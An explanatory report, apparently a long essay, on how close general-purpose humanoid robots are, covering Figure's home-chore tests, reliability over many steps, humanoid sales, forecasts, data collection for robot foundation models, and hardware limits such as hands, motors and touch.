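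| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last number as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

The "human-behaviour data" is Index, a collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week. Figure trained one version of the model on Index first and another from scratch, then gave both the same examples of the three chores. Nothing else differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of Index well. Little of Index showed the chores themselves, as none of the three made up more than 1.9% of it.

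The jump from 8% to 56% overstates how much robots improved in 2026, though. The weaker version had no general training before it learned the chores. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network that other developers had trained on images and text, so it might have scored well above 8% in the same homes.

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the examples it used to teach the chores. But it did teach each chore, using examples from elsewhere, and this produced a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each one. The test therefore shows transfer to new places and objects but not to new tasks, and a robot that had learned only these three chores would be far from general-purpose.

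The robots were slow at some chores. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's video, though tidying a living room took only about a minute and a half. When the robot failed to grasp the last object in the living room, it changed its angle and tried again.

Even 56% is far above what robots usually manage in homes. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Figure chose its own three chores and trained for them.

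### Is this transfer?

Two of Figure's competitors criticised the results within days, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Homes contain breakable objects, children and pets, so people can't leave a robot alone if it only sometimes succeeds. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so a 44% failure rate proves that Figure's approach does not generalise at all.

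Zhao's point is right, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the robot's skills transferred. Ensslen's definition seems too strict. A robot that succeeds in 62% of its attempts to fold towels, both in its own laboratory and in a stranger's house, has transferred its skill perfectly, even though it isn't very good at folding towels. Comparing success rates in familiar and unfamiliar homes would settle whether the skills transferred.

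Figure has published something close to this, comparing Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model trained on data from the test location. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, which suggests unfamiliar surroundings cause only some of the failures. The evidence is thin, however, and comes from the company selling the robot. The reporter for 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A cluttered house in Mumbai or Glasgow might be much harder.

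Independent tests would help, but they are expensive. They require either large-scale simulation or real robots, and someone has to reset the room after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, an attempt to share this work among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot models. Some teams that volunteered often didn't finish the evaluations they had taken on.

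### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability p^n. A robot with a 95% success rate per step completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time, and one with a 99.9% success rate completes it about 99% of the time.

Real chores often have more than ten steps. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that in January 2026 a Figure robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 separate actions. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tasks for its robot models that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

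| Success per step | 10 steps | 61 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 4% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 54% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

The same arithmetic can be used to work out reliability per object from the success rate for a whole chore. Helix 2.5 put away all the toys in 40% of attempts. With about 14 toys per attempt, it dealt with each toy correctly almost 94% of the time. The figure for each towel is about 89%. The robot handled individual objects most reliably in the chore with the lowest score, which was low because there were so many toys.

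Sunday Robotics reports that its model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Sunday counted single garments, while Figure's 62% is for sets of four. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's model would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is still much better than Figure's result, though the items were different and Figure's robot also had to put each towel in a basket.

Rivière and Denain think that a home robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large market, even at about $20,000. To clear 14 toys 90% of the time, Helix 2.5 would need to succeed with more than 99.2% of toys, so its failure rate per toy would have to fall about eightfold.

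This is less daunting than it sounds, because the formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, and often the robot can try again. If it fails a step 5% of the time, notices, and fails the second attempt 5% of the time too, the failure rate per step drops to 0.25%, and ten steps succeed about 98% of the time instead of 60%. This makes the second grasp in Figure's living-room video more significant than it looks. Retrying can't fix a broken glass or burnt onions, which is one reason cooking is so hard. It also doesn't help if the robot repeats its mistake for the same reason.

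### Who is buying humanoids

Reliability has not held back sales. Companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to data from the market researcher IDC in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint counted about 22,000 for the same period. Factories still install far more ordinary industrial robots than that.

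Most humanoid robots shipped worldwide are Chinese, but the share is unclear. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's report both cite IDC, but Koetsier's report gives 95%. One number might refer to robots shipped within China and the other to robots made by Chinese companies.

In August 2026, The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reported that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of the year, or around 13,000, may have gone to training centres. There, people demonstrate jobs such as making coffee or stocking shelves while robots copy them, producing data for training better robots. China has 53 of these centres and is planning or building another 34. About four-fifths have state backing, and local officials can use them to prop up demand for locally made robots.

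If the estimate is right, about half of the humanoids shipped worldwide in those six months went to help make future humanoids useful. High sales are therefore weak evidence of what the robots can do, but they do show that companies can build tens of thousands of robot bodies a year, which will matter if the software improves.

Other buyers have since become more important. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that, according to Counterpoint, third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places. A theme park robot may be there to entertain people, so this growth is only slightly better evidence of useful work.

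Some robots have done factory jobs, which are better evidence. Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW plant in South Carolina and contributed to over 30,000 cars, by Fox's account. That is about three parts per car, which suggests one narrow job repeated many times. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This task is hard because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. Agility Robotics, an American company whose shares began trading in November, will have to publish regular results, so outsiders should soon get a better idea of demand. Black says the high cost of its robots is holding back wider use.

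### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best available guide to how long it takes to get from a good prototype to a common product. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and soon had cars driving themselves on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Waymo opened a service without drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, about 11 years after the project began. It took another six years to reach the present scale of more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

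Waymo's driverless cars seem to be very safe. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Rare situations still cause trouble. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

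General-purpose robots will arguably take even longer. Driving is a single task on roads with standard markings and rules, and getting around is a forgiving kind of task. A home robot has to do dozens of different tasks in places with no such standards.

But there are good reasons to expect the opposite. A car that makes a serious mistake at speed can kill someone, so Waymo needed very high reliability before it could sell rides. A slow robot that drops a towel does no harm, and its owner may pay for one that gets the laundry right nine times out of ten. Companies can also start with easy jobs and add harder ones, and they can use foundation models and large collections of human data, which didn't exist for most of Waymo's history.

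The delay between first demonstration and wide use will probably depend on the job. A robot that folds towels in a laundry could spread quickly once it works, while one that lifts elderly people out of bed has to meet a safety standard more like Waymo's. Where a mistake is dangerous, ten years seems a reasonable guess.

### Forecasts

The best-known forecasts that include physical work are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

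These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead it was 69 years later. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the group asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver. The change in wording moved the forecast, perhaps because picturing an actual surgeon brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The previous year's survey had given much later dates, 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

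Newer forecasts mostly count robots, which avoids this problem but leaves out what the robots will be able to do. The Economist expected Chinese companies to sell 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could be making about 450,000 a year by 2030. That would require growth of about 73% a year, well below the current rate. Morgan Stanley also expects more than a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050, as Shah (2026) mentions in *They're coming for our bodies*. Starting from 450,000 a year, production would have to grow by almost 40% a year for two decades to reach that number, even if none of the robots wore out. Shah, who is scornful of the project, also notes that Elon Musk hopes to make a million of Tesla's Optimus robots a year.

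In August The Economist wrote that a commercial market for humanoids was unlikely to emerge this decade. By late November it had published a briefing, *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), which suggested humanoids might arrive in homes first. Figure's test took place between the two articles.

The August view now looks too pessimistic about simple chores. Robots can already do a few of them in unfamiliar homes about half the time. Scientific American reported that a Physical Intelligence robot quickly completed 11 of Holson's 15 challenges, so an eightfold drop in errors within three years wouldn't be surprising. But a robot with the all-round competence of an ordinary adult would have to cook from a new recipe or assemble furniture it had never trained on, and as of February no robot had attempted most of either task. A working prototype seems possible in the early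 2030s, but there is too little evidence to be confident of any date.

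## Is robotics held back by software and data?

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI reports that people were apparently controlling them remotely, so the robots' bodies were good enough to tend a bar but their software wasn't. Robots can often do much more with a person at the controls than alone, which is the main reason to think that software, and the data to train it, holds robotics back.

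### The teleoperation argument

A contributor to the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* makes roughly this argument:

1. A person can make an existing robot do useful work by remote control.
2. The robot's body is the same when software controls it.
3. So what the robot lacks is software that controls it as well as a person does.

The contributor's examples include folding sheets, moving boxes and getting around a cluttered room. If a cheap program could control a robot as well as a person with the same sensors and practice, the contributor would expect billions of robots within a few years. Similar evidence predates the current humanoids. The roboticist Jang (2020) recalls that Willow Garage, a pioneer of home robots, showed its PR2 robot tidying a room under remote control.

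Teleoperated robots can do many household tasks, but slowly. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) compared people's bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms. It tested each method 40 times on each of ten tasks.

| Task | Bare hands | Best remote controls | Virtual-reality controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 22 s | 157 s | 234 s |
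| Taking out a pen and uncapping it | 7 s | 31 s | 52 s |
| Pouring water | 12 s | 78 s | 104 s |
| Picking up a spoon | 19 s | 174 s | 328 s |
| Scooping rice | 11 s | 41 s | 74 s |
| Successes on all ten tasks | 397 of 400 | 394 of 400 | 309 of 400 |

Even with the best controls, the ten tasks took about four to nine times as long as they did by hand. But the success rate rose from 77% with virtual reality controls to 98.5% with the best ones, so the robot's body did not cause most of the failures with virtual reality. Software accounts for some of the improvement, because the best controls include a model that estimates when an attempt is about to go wrong and makes the operator's levers harder to push in that direction.

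Longer jobs are harder for teleoperators too. In *UniBiDex* (2026), four people used robot arms to tidy a kitchen by unpacking items, organising a shelf, folding and placing a towel, and attaching a clamp. They finished the whole job in 75% of attempts when they moved a pair of model arms that the robot copied, and in 60% with virtual reality. The rates were 57% and 45% with older versions of the same two kinds of controls, and few employers would accept any of the four.

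Some of the slowness comes from the operator rather than the robot. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, they see the scene through cameras, and the robot responds with a delay. They also need practice. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) found that on the fourth attempt, a task from eye surgery took 111 seconds by remote control and 37 by hand, but the gap had shrunk by about 27 seconds with each attempt.

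The robotics company Generalist reports in *GEN-1* (April 2026) that its model can work faster than the human demonstrations it learned from, and that it folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. A teleoperator's performance is therefore a minimum for what the robot's body can do, which strengthens the argument that software and data are holding robotics back.

The body does stay the same, but a job requires more of it than a demonstration does. A short remote-controlled session can't show that a robot would last a whole shift. One humanoid that researchers controlled remotely in 2025 tended to overheat after five to ten minutes.

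"Control" also includes recognising the objects, deciding what to do first, noticing when the towel is slipping, and using sight to make up for the robot's poor sense of touch, all of which the teleoperator does. Software that did all this as well as a person might be nearly as hard to build as human-level AI. The argument locates the problem, but it is no reason to think that anyone will solve it soon.

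On one task, though, software has already caught up with human operators. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues compare a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence with ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice. The task was to fold a shirt using a pair of industrial arms. The operators had never folded shirts with those arms, and the model had no data of the arms folding any laundry. On a first try, the operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

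Some contributors to the forum thread say that the real obstacle is cost, since people are still cheaper than robots for many jobs and a special-purpose machine is often cheaper than a flexible one. Another replies that cost depends on software, because cheap hardware could do a great deal if the software were perfect, but without such software companies have to pay for better sensors, softer grippers and tidier surroundings. This seems right, so some of the apparent cost of hardware comes from poor software.

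### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record their exact hand movements while making a sandwich. In a Science Robotics editorial, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model (Goldberg, 2025, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*). Robots need video paired with the matching motor commands, and the largest such dataset that teleoperators had produced amounted to about one year.

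Goldberg adds that at the current rate, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years. Companies have since sped up. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings (about 31 years) in November 2025 and more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) by April 2026. These recordings come mostly from people wearing devices on their hands, so they aren't the kind of data Goldberg was counting. But measured in hours alone, the gap shrank from a factor of 100,000 to less than 1,800 in eight months.

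How long the rest will take depends on whether collection keeps accelerating. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist's rate in November 2025, it would take about 1,700 years. If the dataset kept doubling every five or six months, it would take about five years. However, Generalist's two totals fit a steady 10,000 hours a week almost as well as they fit steady doubling.

Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. But four years is only about 35,000 hours, even counting sleep, which is less than a tenth of what Generalist has recorded. Children may need fewer hours because they have better data, which includes touch and the results of their own actions, because they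 have a better way of learning, or because evolution gave them a head start.

### Four sources of data

**Teleoperated demonstrations** are the most directly useful, because the robot records its own joint positions and camera images while a person controls it. They are also expensive, because an hour of data takes at least an hour of skilled labour, which Goldberg likens to puppeteering. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Generalist adds that teleoperation produces slow movements that lack fluency.

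**Wearable recordings** avoid this by leaving out the robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's "data hands", pincers that people wear while doing manual work. They record small movements and images while letting people work at a natural speed. But a person's arm doesn't move like a robot's. A reader commenting on an essay by the roboticist Sergey Levine points out that hand-held grippers may capture the grasp but miss the robot's full dynamics. GEN-1 therefore still needs about an hour of robot data for each task.

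Ordinary video would be even cheaper, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of it. But a flat image doesn't give the exact position of each finger in three dimensions, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

**Simulation** lets a robot practise thousands of times faster than it could in reality. It is less reliable for handling objects than for walking, because handling depends on friction and on slight changes in the shape of whatever the robot touches. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a grip that works perfectly in the simulator can fail in reality.

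**Trial and error on real robots** gets the friction right, but the robots' mistakes damage them as they learn. Jang (2021) wrote in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* that five-fingered hands lasted only a few hundred trials before they started to wear down or break. Legged robots used to have the same problem. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that a robot with conventional motors breaks when it meets an obstacle during training. Kim developed springier motors, and reinforcement learning then solved much of the problem of walking on two legs. The learning method had existed for years, so in that case hardware had been holding robotics back.

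Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg recommends making such machines reliable enough to be worth using by combining learning with conventional engineering, in which people write out the geometry and physics step by step. The data these machines collect lacks variety, because sorting packages teaches a robot little about handling shirts. Only general-purpose robots could collect data on everything, and they don't exist yet. Goldberg hopes companies can build general-purpose robots gradually by moving from one skill to a similar one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

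### From images to movement

A robot foundation model predicts movements in somewhat the way a language model predicts words. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. If someone asks a robot to clean the kitchen, the full system works like this:

1. A planning model picks the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show once that step has gone well. It draws a new picture when the step changes, or after four seconds.
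3. The main network takes in this picture, the written instructions, the positions of the robot's joints, and views from up to four cameras, including a few seconds of history.
4. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 movements.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, which takes most of Physical Intelligence's robots half a second or less. Meanwhile the model prepares the next sequence from newer images.

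A task often has several good solutions, and starting from random numbers lets the network settle on one of them. A robot could pick up a shirt by either sleeve, for example, but a network that averaged the two choices would reach for the middle.

Developers train the network on recordings, adjusting it to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the sequence of movements in a recording, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered just before those movements, and C is the context, such as the instruction. π is the probability the network assigns to those movements, so training makes the recorded movements more probable in the situations where they occurred.

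The drawback is that the network will learn clumsy movements as readily as good ones. Developers used to throw out poor recordings to avoid this. Ai and colleagues instead keep them and add labels for speed, quality on a scale of one to five, and mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask for quality five and no mistakes.

### Does more data help?

Ai and colleagues used laundry tasks to test the labels. They sorted their recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse. So more data helps only if the training method works with recordings of mixed quality.

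The variety of the data also matters. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made π0.7 much worse at short tasks it had never practised. A version that lost a random fifth instead did significantly better. Both had the same amount of data, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

Generalist has done the most to measure the effect of quantity. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), it trained models on different amounts of general data, gave them further training on particular tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

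L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of general data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion, which depends on α. If α were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as much data, but if it were 0.1, it would take about a thousand times as much.

Models with more general training also succeeded more often in Generalist's blind tests on real robots, which measured task completion rather than movement prediction. Model size mattered too, as models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

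Generalist concluded that data no longer limits robotics. This seems too strong, since error that keeps falling as data grows is a sign that more data would help. The company instead showed that it could collect data quickly and that its models could use that data.

GEN-1 followed five months later with nearly twice as much data and much better results.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
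|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is fairly clear evidence that general training helps, because it compares versions of GEN-0 with and without it. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist also changed its training methods, added learning from experience, and improved how the model runs on the robot. The data less than doubled while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, so the new methods probably account for much of the improvement. The tasks are also simple, and Generalist says some others it tried did not reach 99%.

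### Learning new tasks

High success rates on three tasks don't make a robot general-purpose. Figure's Helix 2.5, for example, worked in unfamiliar homes but had learned each chore beforehand. Two other models have made some progress on new tasks.

In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), Generalist gave its model a single demonstration of a task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, although Generalist had not designed it to learn this way. After ten brief rounds of training on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. Generalist compares the one-demonstration result to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

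GEN-1.5 can also do a task differently from how it was shown. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched the model's training data for anyone using a dustpan this way and found nothing similar. Generalist could have missed an example among the nearly 1.9 million scenes, but the model was at least not copying the demonstration.

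π0.7 can do some short new tasks on request, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker. Longer ones defeat it. If someone simply asks it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which it had no robot data for, it fails. But a person can talk it through the job, telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato and so on. Ai and colleagues then trained the planning model on these spoken instructions, and the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with a coach. Nobody had to demonstrate any movements. If this works more widely, teaching a robot a new job could become much cheaper, because most people can give instructions and few are expert teleoperators.

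All these results come from the companies that built the models and chose the tasks. The tasks are also short. The air fryer job and others like it take up to five minutes, and GEN-1.5 has a memory of 30 seconds. Rebuilding an engine takes hours, and the robot would have to remember which bolts it had already tightened.

### Unused computing power

If a lack of data limits robots, developers should be using less computing power than they could buy, since extra computing power is of little use without data to process. Epoch AI found this pattern. In August 2025, the leading models for robot manipulation used about 1% as much computing power in training as the leading AI models in other fields. By Epoch's trend lines, robotics had reached the level of computing power that other AI reached in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

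Even the 1% figure overstates the computing power used for robotics itself, because many robot models start from a language or image model and Epoch counts the computing power used for those too. The most it found for the robot-specific part was about 10^23 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the trend for leading AI models.

Many of the best manipulation models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes, so these companies could have trained them with more computing power. Epoch infers that they couldn't yet use more effectively, because of scarce data and perhaps the limits of robot hardware. If that changes, robots could improve quickly, since developers could catch up on several years of growth in computing power without waiting for new chips.

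The finding is consistent with a shortage of data but doesn't prove that it holds robotics back. Epoch's view that data is scarce rests on conversations with experts and public commentary, and limited hardware or weak demand could also explain low spending. Epoch also left out many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their training. Its figures end in mid-2025, before any of the GEN models. Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 continuously for more than eight months by August 2026, so the 1% figure may be out of date, although leading AI models have also grown since mid-2025.

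### The objection that more data won't be enough

LeCun thinks the industry is collecting data for the wrong kind of model. In a 2025 talk at MIT, he said none of the new humanoid companies knows how to make robots "smart enough to be generally useful" (The Mainstream, *Meta AI scientist warns the humanoid robot industry is entering a bubble*). Companies can train a robot for a particular task, but according to Geeky Gadgets, LeCun thinks more data of this kind brings only small improvements and leaves robots unable to adapt to new tasks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also doubts that spending billions on training will make current humanoids dexterous.

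LeCun instead proposes a model that learns how the world behaves mainly by watching it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes an example, V-JEPA 2, which learns from a huge amount of internet video and only a little robot data. Once such a model can predict what will happen next, a robot can use the predictions to plan. This would make the shortage of robot data much less important.

After LeCun spoke, GEN-1.5 learned tasks from single demonstrations. That is some evidence against the claim that models trained on ever more data can't adapt, but a 59% success rate on tasks lasting seconds doesn't refute it. The two approaches also overlap. π0.7 pictures the near future with an image generator that its developers call a world model, which is also LeCun's term. The generator helped most when the robot had to do something unlike its training, such as putting food back in the fridge when every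 recording showed food being taken out.

Harder tasks would be a better test. In January 2026, Holson published a second set of challenges, which include hammering a nail, catching an egg without breaking it, and frying one sunny-side up. Within months, robots had managed most of the first set at least some of the time, but by late summer Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new ones. LeCun's objection will look weak if models like GEN-1.5 can learn each of the new tasks from a few demonstrations. If each takes hundreds, as the sock did, he will have a good case that general-purpose robots need a different kind of learning.

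## Is robotics held back by hardware?

Physical Intelligence's robot could not have completed two of Holson's challenges with any software. One was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the gripper also couldn't peel an orange, the other challenge, without a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow.

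Even a perfect program would have failed at both tasks, but most hardware limits are less absolute. A robot's body may be able to do a job, but only slowly, for ten minutes at a time, or until a finger breaks.

### Strength and fingers

An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares this with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand. Some robots are strong enough to do heavy work, such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than people do. But it is hard to fit that strength into a hand-sized device with many joints that move independently.

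A human hand has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, according to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026). A robot hand usually needs a motor for each one. Tesla doubled its Optimus hand's degrees of freedom from 11 to 22 in 2024, and it saves space by putting the motors in the forearm and pulling the fingers with artificial tendons, as 박 reports in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (2026). So the best robot hands can now move in nearly as many ways as human hands, though not necessarily precisely. Elon Musk has said that the hand and forearm are harder to develop than the rest of the robot.

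Most working robots avoid the problem by using suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. An IEEE Spectrum article said a year later that human-like hands were good only for research and demonstrations for now, because they tend to be very fragile, very expensive or both (quoted in Dave Lee, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, 2026). Boston Dynamics settled for three fingers and a thumb on its humanoid, Atlas.

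### Motors, heat and batteries

The turning force of an electric motor is proportional to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force produces about four times as much heat. A motor also heats up when it holds a load still, which is why crouching strains a robot's leg motors. According to Inference Magazine, electric motors are weak for their weight and get much worse as they get smaller, which is a particular problem for fingers.

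Gears help by trading speed for force. With a gear ratio of N, the joint gets about N times the motor's turning force, but anything that pushes on the joint must also work against the motor's inertia multiplied by N². A highly geared arm is therefore strong but unyielding. If it bumps into a table, the motor can't give way quickly enough, and something may break.

Walking robots had this problem until Sangbae Kim developed springier motors for MIT's Cheetah robots. The current in these motors also tracks force closely, so each motor can double as a force sensor, as Quanta Magazine explains. Mass production for other industries kept costs down. Cheap motors for electric skateboards and power drills turned out to suit robots with only minor changes, according to the robotics researcher Ryan Julian, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*.

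Walking robots needed better hardware before learning could work, but better control later made some of that hardware unnecessary. Older versions of Agility's humanoid Digit had fibreglass springs, but its motors can now imitate springs, according to a comment under Brooks's essay, apparently from someone at the company. The same could happen with robot hands, but a finger has much less room than a leg for a large motor with few gears.

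Overheating is still a problem, though a shrinking one. Understanding AI cites Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis on the G1, a popular low-cost humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. A year or two ago, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, then had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. Now it works for 5 to 15 minutes and cools for 10, so it can work 33% to 60% of the time, up from around 10%. But a robot that has to cool down half the time still can't make up for being slow by working twenty hours a day.

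Batteries seem to be a less serious limit. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI imagines a typical prototype lasting an hour or two on a charge. But a robot can swap batteries, and an arm bolted to a bench can plug into the wall. Julian says batteries have also become denser, more powerful and cheaper.

Robots with legs are more dangerous when they lose power, because most of them fall over. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. Doubling a humanoid's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, so a full-size one can be dangerous even if a small one seems safe. Robots with wheels avoid this danger but can't climb stairs.

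### Touch

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine found one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, with 94. The best robot hands now have far more. The SharpaWave hand, from the Singaporean company Sharpa, has more than 1,000 sensing points on every fingertip, plus a tiny camera, according to 박.

Sharpa has therefore matched the number of touch receptors in human fingertips, but people have several kinds of receptor, including some that respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. They also sense force through their muscles and tendons, and they feel touch all over their skin.

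Some touch tasks may need surprisingly little hardware. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) is an interview with Zaki Hussein, founder of the sensor company Touchlab, and Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot. Touchlab's artificial skin helped a robot hold a piece of ice as it melted and became more slippery. Hussein says the experiment suggested that detecting slip may not require the most elaborate sensors or very fast readings. The sensor does have to be soft, because a rigid one distorts the force it measures, and durable enough for repeated use. The robot also needs software that can interpret the signals from new objects, so better sensors solve only part of the problem.

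To show how much people rely on touch, Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights the match, though, even after a lifetime of learning to use her hands with touch. A robot that learned without touch from the start might cope better.

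One of Brooks's readers cites a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replies that she works as a law clerk, and that videos show her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires. This seems a fair answer to the claim that touch is unnecessary, but her case still shows that a person can do a lot without it.

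### Brooks's argument about video

Brooks's main claim is that humanoids won't become dexterous by learning from video. Machine learning has worked very well with speech, images and text, but he argues that in each case engineers fed it data in a carefully chosen form. With speech, they built on decades of work by telephone companies, which had learned to compress a voice while keeping everything a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

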